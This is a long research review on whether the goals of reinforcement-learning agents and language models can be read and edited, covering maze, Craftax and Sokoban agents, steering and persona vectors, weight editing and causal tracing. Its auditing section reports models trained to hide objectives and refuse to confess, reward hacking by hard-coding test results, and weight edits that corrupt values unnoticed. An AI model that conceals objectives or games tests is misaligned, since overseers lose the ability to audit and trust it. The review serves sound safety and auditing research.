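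The agent seems more likely to go for cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the path to it is long. This is odd, because the agent can't walk through walls. The effect is small, though, since the model's predictions are still right in 81.7% of mazes when that distance is left out. Editing this agent's goal therefore means dealing with two goals, and with features of the maze that influence which one the agent pursues.

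### Writing a false cheese into the network

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 that become strongly active where the cheese is.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the team replaced their values with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should redirect the agent when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and make no difference when it was in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese had been in a different place, and in 11% when it had been in the same place.

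The 11% means that the channels also carry information besides the cheese's position, and a broader check suggests that this other information matters quite a lot. The team averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping the channels changed the probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's position was random and 0.88% when it was the same, so about 70% of the change occurred even when the position matched. Swapping 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed the probabilities by 0.5–0.6%. The cheese's position hardly affects the best move at most squares, which may dilute the average, but "cheese-tracking" is only an approximate label for these channels.

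The team then specified a position by hand, setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5 and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work everywhere, and it was harder the further the target square was from the agent's usual path to the top-right corner.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to each square. If the correct steps have probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_t, the score is:

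(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

This is a typical probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference is larger than it looks, because it compounds. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it does so 2.6% of the time. (An agent that makes a wrong turn may still arrive later, so these figures understate how often it gets there.)

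Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found and the edits did not change. This is a common problem in editing trained networks. Unlike a thermostat, which has one dial, the maze agent has at least 11 partial copies of the cheese's position, and if only some are changed, the rest no longer match them.

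### Did the edit change a goal or a belief?

Mini and colleagues call these channels "goal representations", but they could equally be the agent's record of where the cheese is. Suppose a woman is walking to the kitchen for milk, and someone tells her, falsely, that the milk is in the garage, so she turns round and goes there. Her belief has changed, but she still wants milk. Persuading her to want bread instead would have changed her goal. An observer who sees only that she changed direction can't tell whether her belief or her goal changed.

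Most of the evidence from the maze suggests that the edit changes where the agent believes there is cheese, but not its preference between cheese and corner. The edited agent treats the written-in position much as it treats real cheese, which it also ignores in some mazes. When the team swapped in values from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the agent often ignored that position too and went to the corner.

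A second experiment supports this reading. The team recorded the activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a loss of desire for cheese should apply wherever the cheese is. In several mazes the agent behaved exactly as it did when the team hid the cheese, though in a few it did not. Adding the vector had no effect, which also fits, since cheese already in plain view can't become much more visible.

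A vector for the top-right corner is a better candidate for a goal edit. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that a path led all the way to the corner, then computed the vector by subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector drew the agent further into the corner. The researchers suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. But since the mazes differ in whether a path reaches the corner, the vector may instead signal to the later layers that the path is open. If the vector did raise the priority, subtracting it should have made the agent avoid the corner, but the agent did not avoid it.

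The line between the two kinds of edit is not always sharp. Somewhere, the network has to turn its record of the cheese's location into a destination. An experimenter who changed only the destination, and left the record alone, would really be changing the goal, though only briefly. The maze experiments don't separate the record from the destination.

One practical test of whether an edit changed the agent's goal is whether it still works in a new maze. An agent rewritten to seek keys would go to the key in any maze. The edit to channel 55 specifies a square, so for each maze the experimenter has to do part of the agent's job by finding the key, then write in its position.

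Goals and beliefs are easier to separate in a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a description of its goal as an input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes such an agent, which moves towards places whose internal representation resembles the goal's. The researchers changed the representation of one patch of the environment to match that of the goal. The agent often detoured through the patch, even on runs where it went on to reach the real goal. Its goal input stayed the same, so the edit changed only how the agent represented its surroundings.

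### Transplanting weights in Craftax

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, an undated post that cites papers from 2025, describes the most direct attempt to carry out Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search. The agent has about five million weights and plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It earns rewards for many achievements, such as collecting materials, making tools and killing monsters.

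The researcher chose this game because it seemed likely to encourage general planning. Many achievements depend on others. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Most achievements also need the same skills, such as navigating and staying alive. An agent that could set itself the goal of getting wood, and then of making a table, would benefit from a planning process that accepts different goals.

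The researcher first looked for a current goal in the agent's activations. Probes tried to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were highly accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's raw observations, because what the agent is carrying and what is nearby are usually enough to guess what it will do next. The probes found nothing more about its goals in the activations, so the agent fails the test of readability, at least for these four candidates and this type of probe. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals either.

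Editing the weights worked much better. The researcher made copies of the agent and trained each one further under a new reward, while penalising large changes to the weights. Each copy was rewarded for only one of 12 tasks, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. The researcher then transplanted the weights that had changed most in a copy into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to earn as much as the retrained copy under the new reward.

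The transplanted weights seem specific to their tasks. When the researcher repeated the retraining five times with different random game worlds, the same weights tended to change most each time. Five random sets of 2,500 weights, out of five million, would almost never share even one. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped a lot with those for hunting skeletons, as one might expect, because the tasks require similar skills. An agent that received the weights for two tasks generally pursued both.

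This is good evidence that a small change to the weights can redirect the agent, but it may not be a change of goal in Wentworth's sense. The researcher suspects that the agent has a collection of reflexes and that a transplant strengthens some of them. An agent that already tends to mine coal when it sees coal may just do so more often. It would then resemble the agent on the line of squares that had a separate rule for each square, and retraining would be a convenient way to find which rules to rewrite.

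The method also can't produce a goal that nobody has trained. To make the agent place stone on water, the researcher first had to reward a copy for placing stone on water. The transplant then shows how few weights need to change, but the retrained copy already places stone on water. A general rule for writing new goals would help, such as a way to use the weights for cows and zombies to work out which weights to change for bats. The overlap between similar tasks offers some hope of this, but the researcher found no common set of "goal weights" that could take any value.

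### What retraining leaves behind

The Craftax results measure how much the agent earned under each new reward, so they don't show what happened to its old goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked at this directly in smaller mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents to reach a different object, for 108 agents in all. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects. Most of the objects had never been the agent's goal.

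The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score, s, for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B was:

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If object A scores one point more than object B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in about 90% of the others. Training did not require this consistency, because the reward never depended on a choice between two unfamiliar objects.

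Agents kept some of their earlier preferences after retraining. Those that first learned to reach a cross, for example, still tended to favour crosses after training on a goal that was not a cross. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the new feature gained less appeal than it otherwise would have. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

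These results show a risk in using retraining to write a goal. An agent retrained on a new object may keep pursuing features of the old one in places its designer never checks, whereas a thermostat set to 24 °C keeps no trace of its earlier setting. Brown and Young can predict much of this effect from the agent's training history, using a model with only a few variables. Their scores summarise behaviour, like a setpoint that a physiologist estimates from a mouse's temperature, and don't show where in the network to make an edit.

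### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a type of network that plays it well. Its memory is laid out like the board, and the versions that researchers have studied most closely run three layers of processing three times before every move. Nobody programmed the network to plan or gave it a model of the game.

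Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the agent learned to plan anyway. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Other probes made similar predictions about the agent's own movements. Unlike the Craftax probes, these did far better than probes on the raw observation, so the activations contain information about the agent's future that an observer can't easily get from the board. The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board, and they improve if the agent has time to compute before its first move.

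To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. In the best layer, this made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random directions of the same size. When the edit concerned the path of a box, the agent pushed it along the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random directions.

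Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network with 1.29 million weights. They used difficult levels, which the agent can't solve by pushing each box to the nearest target, and tried to change the direction of arbitrary pushes. The edit worked in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if they counted any new direction that didn't obviously ruin the puzzle as a success.

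A year later, some of the same researchers found that they didn't need probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each of the network's 96 channels and found 59 that store the plan directly. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will go right. Clearing these channels' memory between moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases.

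According to the 2025 paper, the network builds its plans by starting short path segments at the boxes and the targets, then extending them one square at a time until they meet. If a segment runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and weakens it, so another route can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. This is much closer to search than anything the researcher found in the Craftax agent.

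### Why an editable plan is not an editable goal

The successful Sokoban edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal, much as a driver who hears that a bridge is closed takes another road to the same town. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level.

Taufeeque and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that once the edits stopped, the agent would usually form a better plan and follow it. The effect was temporary, like that of injecting extra Z1 into a cell with the antithetic controller. The edited agent also tended to resist pushes that would trap a box against a wall. Both behaviours suggest that something in the network still favours solving the puzzle and corrects the plan. But the team edited only one square at a time, and they note that the rest of the network may simply have contradicted the edit.

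An experimenter could try to send a box somewhere other than a target by editing the network's plan. But they would have to work out the whole route themselves and keep reapplying the edits as the network corrected them, which is the work that changing the goal is supposed to avoid.

In the 2024 paper, the nearest thing to a goal edit used a probe for the target that the agent will fill next. The probe predicted this only moderately well, and editing the activations along its direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in just 4.6% of cases. The later paper identifies eight channels that mainly mark the positions of targets. Writing a false target into them might send a box to the wrong square, but, as with the false cheese in the maze, the goal would be unchanged: the agent would still be trying to push boxes onto targets. Making it push boxes into corners instead would probably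 require changing the many weights that start path segments at targets, because the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into them.

At least one of the network's preferences comes from the speed of a process rather than from a stored value that could be edited, much as the resting level in the bacterial controller comes from two rates. The reward in training penalized each step, and the agent does prefer short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent length. A short route wins because the network extends paths one square at a time, so the two ends of a short route meet sooner. To test this, the team gave the network two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer one. When three squares were missing from the long route and two from the short, it chose the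 short one.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that this network is a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. The evidence for search is strong, but the evidence for a represented objective is weaker. The signals that the team compares to a value are attached to particular moves on particular squares, and they don't describe what counts as a solved puzzle. The team leaves identifying the goal of such a network to future work.

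### Follow-ups in 2026

More recent work has mostly extended the methods for changing how an agent acts. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) takes an agent trained to reach one square and adds offsets to its activations so that it favours one of two routes to it. As in Sokoban, the destination stays the same. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains a second policy to edit a few internal features of a robot controller at every step, while the controller's weights stay fixed. This could make steering more flexible, but the second policy has to keep running for as long as anyone wants the new behaviour.

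*Editing the Goal* (November 2026) tries to change the goal itself in π0.5, the robot policy whose progress readings had no effect on its actions. The robot receives a written instruction, so the researchers know where the goal enters the network. They leave the text alone and change the activations at the word that names the goal, for example by adding the average difference between the activations for two instructions. They chose some of the scenes because changing the instruction itself redirected the robot five times out of five, so an edit that fails there doesn't fail because the robot can't do the other task. They also replace the activations for the rest of the instruction and for the camera images to find out how far the goal has spread from the original word.

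None of the three game-playing agents received a goal in this way. Each trained under one fixed reward scheme, so it could do well without storing its goal in a form that could change. The Sokoban network comes closest to needing the general search process that Wentworth described, because the boxes and targets move from level to level, but its task is always the same. These experiments are fairly good evidence that training on one goal doesn't produce an adjustable goal setting by accident, but they are poor evidence about agents that train on many goals.

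### The three agents on the five tests

The maze agent is the hardest to score. The cheese's position is easy to read from the agent's activations, but it is also visible in the agent's input image, so we learn nothing new about the agent's goal by reading it.

| Test | Maze agent | Craftax agent | Sokoban agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | No. The channels show where the cheese is, but not whether the agent will choose the cheese or the corner. | No. Probes on the activations do no better than probes on the observation. | Not the goal. The plan is readable well in advance. |
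| Writable | Partly. One activation redirects the agent to some squares, but probably by changing a belief. | Partly. Transplanted weights redirect it, perhaps by strengthening reflexes. | Not the goal. Edits change the route, and the agent still solves the level. |
| Separable | Partly. The agent still finds its way, and the cheese and corner vectors can work together, but the 11 channels carry more than the cheese's position. | Unclear. Most pairs of transplants are compatible, but the results cover only the new rewards. | Untested for the goal. Changing the plan leaves the agent able to finish the test levels in most cases. |
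| Lasting | No. The experimenter has to repeat the edit at every step. | Yes. The new weights stay in place. | No. The agent usually returns to a better plan when the edit stops. |
| Open | Partly. The edit can specify only a square, and distant squares often fail. | No. Each new goal requires a retrained copy. | No. The edits choose among ways of solving the same puzzle. |

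## Can the goals of a language model be read and edited?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is a more promising place to look for an adjustable goal than a game-playing agent, because it takes on a new task with each request. Its goal could mean the task in the current request or a lasting aim that training has left in the weights, such as winning the user's approval. Researchers have tried to read and change both.

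### Reading a map and a plan

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on mazes. The model received each maze as text, with one token per square, and had to move to a marked goal square, writing some reasoning before each step. In the smallest mazes (7 × 7 squares), 97.3% of its steps were the best available, compared with 78.7% in the largest (15 × 15). Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference.

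When the team put a useless key in mazes that had no door, the model picked it up 17% of the time, and 75% of its mistaken steps led towards it. The researchers suspect that the model has learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. So even when the prompt names a single goal, other learned associations may also influence where the model goes.

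The team then trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning began. One probe classified each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at best. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time, so the map is probably not encoded in a form that a single weighted sum can recover. The better probe tended to mark several squares around the goal as the goal, but its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position, even in the largest mazes.

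A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. The best version used activations from after the reasoning and got the next step right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were much harder to read. With activations from before the reasoning, the probe got the first five steps all correct in 7.3% of cases at best, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, the next step was easier to read, but the longer plan and the map were both harder to read.

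These probes don't show that a model's goal can be read, because the prompt already marked the goal square. They also decode the square's location, which is closer to the maze agent's record of where the cheese is than to a preference for reaching it. A better test would compare two runs on the same maze, one with instructions to reach the marked square and one with instructions to avoid it.

The map is more useful for explaining mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze as the probe decoded it. Arghal and colleagues infer that many errors come from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than from a weak goal. That's plausible, but the decoded map is a rough measurement. Overall, the model's steps fitted the real maze slightly better than the map.

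The team also tried editing the model's activations by copying them from one run into another, using pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's step in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer did change it, whether at the tokens describing the maze or at those just before the answer. But replacing a description at every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other maze. It changes what the model represents about its surroundings and leaves the instruction to reach the goal square unchanged.

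### Finding an objective that someone has hidden

A stricter test of reading keeps the goal out of the prompt. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how training awards it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who had not been told the objective found it. This shows that people can uncover a trained-in objective. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) notes that the teams had tools for prompting the model as well as for inspecting its internals, so the result is weaker evidence that people can read an objective from activations.

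Sheshadri and colleagues separated the two kinds of tool. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Most of their analysis covers versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They taught half of the models their behaviour with example conversations and the other half with documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

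The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. One had the model continue raw text instead of replying in a chat format, while a second AI supplied a wide variety of openings. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Without the second AI, the same method gave no improvement, so much of the gain came from trying many different openings.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less. The average success rate across five of them rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, and fell slightly on those trained most thoroughly not to confess. One of these tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 when it could see the features, several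 of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. With two of the prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

Part of the difficulty came from the investigator. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better with the same features. But narrow training like this tends to leave clear traces, so an objective that arose gradually in ordinary training could be harder to find.

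Many of the 14 behaviours are also not goals. Becoming steadily more peppy during a conversation, for example, is a trait. Trying to make users emotionally attached is closer to a goal, since the model is supposed to steer conversations towards a particular result.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (July 2026) reports a cleaner reading, from models trained to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, argue for Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers looked for features that were more active when a model was pursuing its objective than in control conversations. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature matched the model's objective, and the texts that activated it most named that objective. But the activations came from full transcripts in which the model was already recommending the mousse, and the researchers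 knew which conversations to compare. The feature may only mark the topic of mousse. Finding it active in a conversation where the model had not yet mentioned dessert would be more convincing.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* addresses the related problem of working out what a model's training rewarded and listing it in plain words. Its lists include longer responses and greater permissiveness about illegal acts. Such lists could be very useful for catching a badly designed reward. But what a model now pursues can differ from what its training rewarded, as with the agent in the mazes with red doors.

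### How to compute a steering vector

The usual tool for changing a model's behaviour is a steering vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested a standard way of making one from contrasting examples. Each example is a question, x, with two answers: y⁺ shows the behaviour and y⁻ does not. If the behaviour is honesty and the question is whether the sky is often blue, y⁺ is "Yes" and y⁻ is "No". The researchers run the model on both versions, record the activations a at one layer, and average the differences:

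s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

While the model answers a new question, they add λs to its activations at that layer, where λ sets the strength.

Suppose the layer has only two activations. For one question they are (3, 1) with the honest answer and (1, 0) with the dishonest one, a difference of (2, 1). For another they are (2, 4) and (0, 5), a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is (2, 0), because the first activation is 2 higher with the honest answer both times and the differences in the second cancel. If the activations on a new question are (1, 3), steering at full strength adds (2, 0) and makes them (3, 3).

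The method depends on the behaviour having roughly the same direction everywhere. If the second difference had been (−2, 1), the average would have been (0, 1). Honesty would still have changed the first number by two in each pair, but in opposite directions, so the changes would have cancelled out in the vector.

### How reliable is steering?

Braun and colleagues made steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and tested each on 500 questions with two possible answers. Steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours, so steering can be unreliable even when it improves the average.

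The researchers tried seven ways of wording the training examples, and none clearly beat the others. The resulting vectors could point in very different directions even when they came from the same questions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. How well steering worked depended much more on the behaviour than on the wording. It worked best where the differences from individual examples pointed the same way, as in the first calculation above, and where activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the vector. In a longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that many behaviours are too irregular for a single straight direction to capture.

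These results all come from one old model answering multiple-choice questions, but papers from 2026 extend and mostly support them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines 24 families of concepts. Steering towards a chosen continent raised the probability of the target words by 0.77 in one model, but steering on whether a number is odd or even typically moved it by less than 0.01. A concept can be present in the activations in a tangled form that can't be steered by adding a vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also reports that several studies have found one fixed steering strength too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

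How well a steering vector works also depends on where in the text it is taken from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors from the text of an answer with vectors from the last token before the answer begins. Vectors from the answer are weak, even though the answer displays the behaviour. The best vectors come from that last token, when the prompt asks for the behaviour. This suggests that a good steering vector captures something like a task the model is about to carry out, which is closer to a goal than a topic is. The vector could also be just a compressed copy of the instruction.

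A vector can also change a behaviour without representing it. Researchers can reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them, with a vector made from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) shows that vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, also reduce it, even though they are made without any examples of sycophancy. The best of them achieved 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect in one model and 98% in another. Reducing sycophancy with a vector is therefore poor evidence that the vector represents the model's setting for sycophancy.

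### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), automates the search for a trait's direction. Someone describes the trait in a sentence or two, and an AI writes five pairs of instructions that encourage or discourage it, along with 40 questions likely to bring it out. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the average difference between its activations in answers that show the trait and in answers that do not. Besides changing a model's manner on purpose, developers can monitor the activations to see whether a trait is growing, and they may be able to subtract a trait that later training introduced by accident, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

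Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied this procedure to ten personality traits and had another AI score the answers from 0 to 100. Five of the traits show how uneven the effects were:

| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
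| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

These are large effects for a method that needs no retraining. On a separate personality benchmark, steering scored 9.60, while models given further training scored 9.61. Vectors can also be combined. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors together raised both traits. Subtracting the "compassionate" vector instead kept the model outgoing but made it less agreeable.

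Dependability could hardly rise because it was already near the top of the scale. The low score for self-interest is more interesting because, of the five traits, it is the most closely related to what a character is trying to get. Feng and colleagues think that safety training makes the model resist it. That may be right, but developers don't encourage carelessness either, and its score rose from 2.8 to 83.8. It may instead be easier to write a manner into a model than a motive, but one trait is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

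The vectors mostly change the model's manner. In one test, the model plays a food-truck owner whose trade association has invited him to weekly meetings while customers are queuing. Without steering, he replies politely that he would like to join but needs to manage his time. With steering, he complains about the generator and the health inspector and says it's tough to commit right now. The steered reply leans a little further towards refusing, so a trait can affect a decision, but his problem and reasons are the same in both versions, and steering hasn't given him a new aim.

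Side effects are harder to assess. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions, probably because anxious people in the training text are often distracted. Increasing one trait can therefore increase the other somewhat. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering modestly reduced a model's performance on other tasks, and strong steering can make the writing worse. Persona vectors therefore don't fully pass the test of separability, because adjusting one trait also slightly changes a few other traits or abilities.

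### Making the change permanent

An edit to the weights lasts, unlike a steering vector. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns steering vectors into such edits by identifying which parts of the network already push in the vector's direction.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read. The parts that write to this total include attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and individual neurons. If h is the input to one of these parts, the edit changes what the part writes as follows:

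new output = old output + λ(k · h)v

Here v is the steering direction. The vector k picks out inputs to which the part already responds by writing along v, so the edit mostly affects those inputs. The number λ depends on g, which measures how closely the part's typical output lines up with v, from −1 to 1. The rule doesn't edit parts whose g is close to zero. With one choice of settings, it subtracts 0.2 from the size of g, divides by 0.3 and keeps the sign. A part with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, a part with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5, and a part with g = 0.1 gets no edit.

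The team used this to make models refuse harmful requests more often, prefer true answers and reason more briefly. At the same level of performance on other tasks, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on brevity. The edits for refusal and truthfulness fell mainly on a few attention heads, while those for brevity were spread over neurons in many layers. The method does well on the tests of lasting and separability. The edits change dispositions. For example, a model that refuses more often has a different rule about which tasks to accept, but it pursues the accepted ones as before.

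Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) come closer to editing values in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They used existing methods for correcting facts to change what a model would do in a described situation. In one example, a student discussing who contributed what to a group project can either give teammates credit, which is the good option, or exaggerate their own part, which is the bad one. Weight edits could reliably move models towards either kind of answer.

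A single edit also changed answers about other situations, improving or worsening them depending on the edit's direction. General abilities barely changed. Llama-3-8B scored 62.2% on a set of factual yes-or-no questions before editing and between 61.0% and 61.8% after weight edits. Editing is therefore a risky way to correct one bad habit, because it also changes the model's other moral judgements. It is also an effective way to corrupt a model unnoticed, since the model's skills stay nearly the same.

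The edit's effect spreads to other situations, which is some evidence that it changes something general, as a change of goal would. But the edit could equally have produced a crude bias towards answers that sound selfish, or towards ones that sound kind. The tests score the model's description of what it would do, so they can't distinguish a model that has adopted a selfish aim from one that has learned to describe selfish behaviour. It would be more informative to give the edited model a long task in which selfishness would require different steps at different times.

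### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Work on factual knowledge has cast serious doubt on an assumption behind most of these methods, that the place to edit something is where the model stores it. To find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, researchers use causal tracing. They scramble the model's activations for "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activations one location at a time to see where doing so brings the answer back.

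In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where edits worked best was largely unrelated to the layer that tracing had picked. Earlier researchers had often edited the traced layer, seen the answer change and taken this as confirmation of the tracing. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer was necessary, or that no other layer would have worked better.

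The running total helps explain this. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and no other layer affects it. An experimenter can change the answer by removing that 3 or by making layer 20 subtract 5, even though layer 20 stores nothing about Paris. In the same way, the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor cools the house without storing its setpoint. Conversely, if several layers carry copies of a fact, erasing it at one of them may have no effect. This could be why copying activations at a single layer never redirected the model in the mazes.

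Later work makes tracing look even less dependable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower changes with the sentence. It was layer 16 for a sentence about what the tower is in the middle of, layer 12 for one about the city where you can find it, and layer 20 for one calling it an iconic structure. But tracing and editing sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In one, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98. In the other, it was only 0.33, because editing kept working well in layers where tracing scores were low. Researchers therefore have to test edits in many places directly.

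*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports a more extreme case involving truthfulness, which, compared with a fact about Paris, is closer to a disposition. The paper starts with an earlier method that uses probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a steering vector to each. Steering those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering 16 randomly chosen heads usually had no effect. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in the chosen heads.

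Wang and Veitch then replaced the standard vectors with the best edit that training could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as retraining the whole model. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five produced the full effect on their own, and the probes had rated none of the five highly. The original contrast came from weak edits that happened to suit the chosen heads.

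This should make us cautious about claims that truthfulness sits in a few attention heads, and about reading the pattern of edits in *Steer2Edit* as evidence for them. That pattern shows where one method of editing is efficient. Having many places to edit helps someone who only wants to change a model, but it makes watching a single place for signs of dishonesty unreliable, since a change elsewhere could make the model dishonest without affecting that place. If an objective can also be changed by edits in many places, success in rewriting it wouldn't show that anyone had located it.

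### A model that returns to the question

Sometimes a model returns to its task while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 38 ordinary things, from mathematics to housekeeping. At every token of the answer, they boosted a feature unrelated to the question. They chose a strength for each feature at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average, because weaker boosts had little effect and stronger ones produced gibberish.

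In one trial, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and boosted a feature for positions of the body. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of trials and ended with a better answer in 3.8%. None of the four smaller models reached 1%. The steering caused the restarts, since there were none in 7,892 trials without it. When the team instructed Llama-3.3-70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of trials and improved in 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so it increased the number of attempts but not their success rate.

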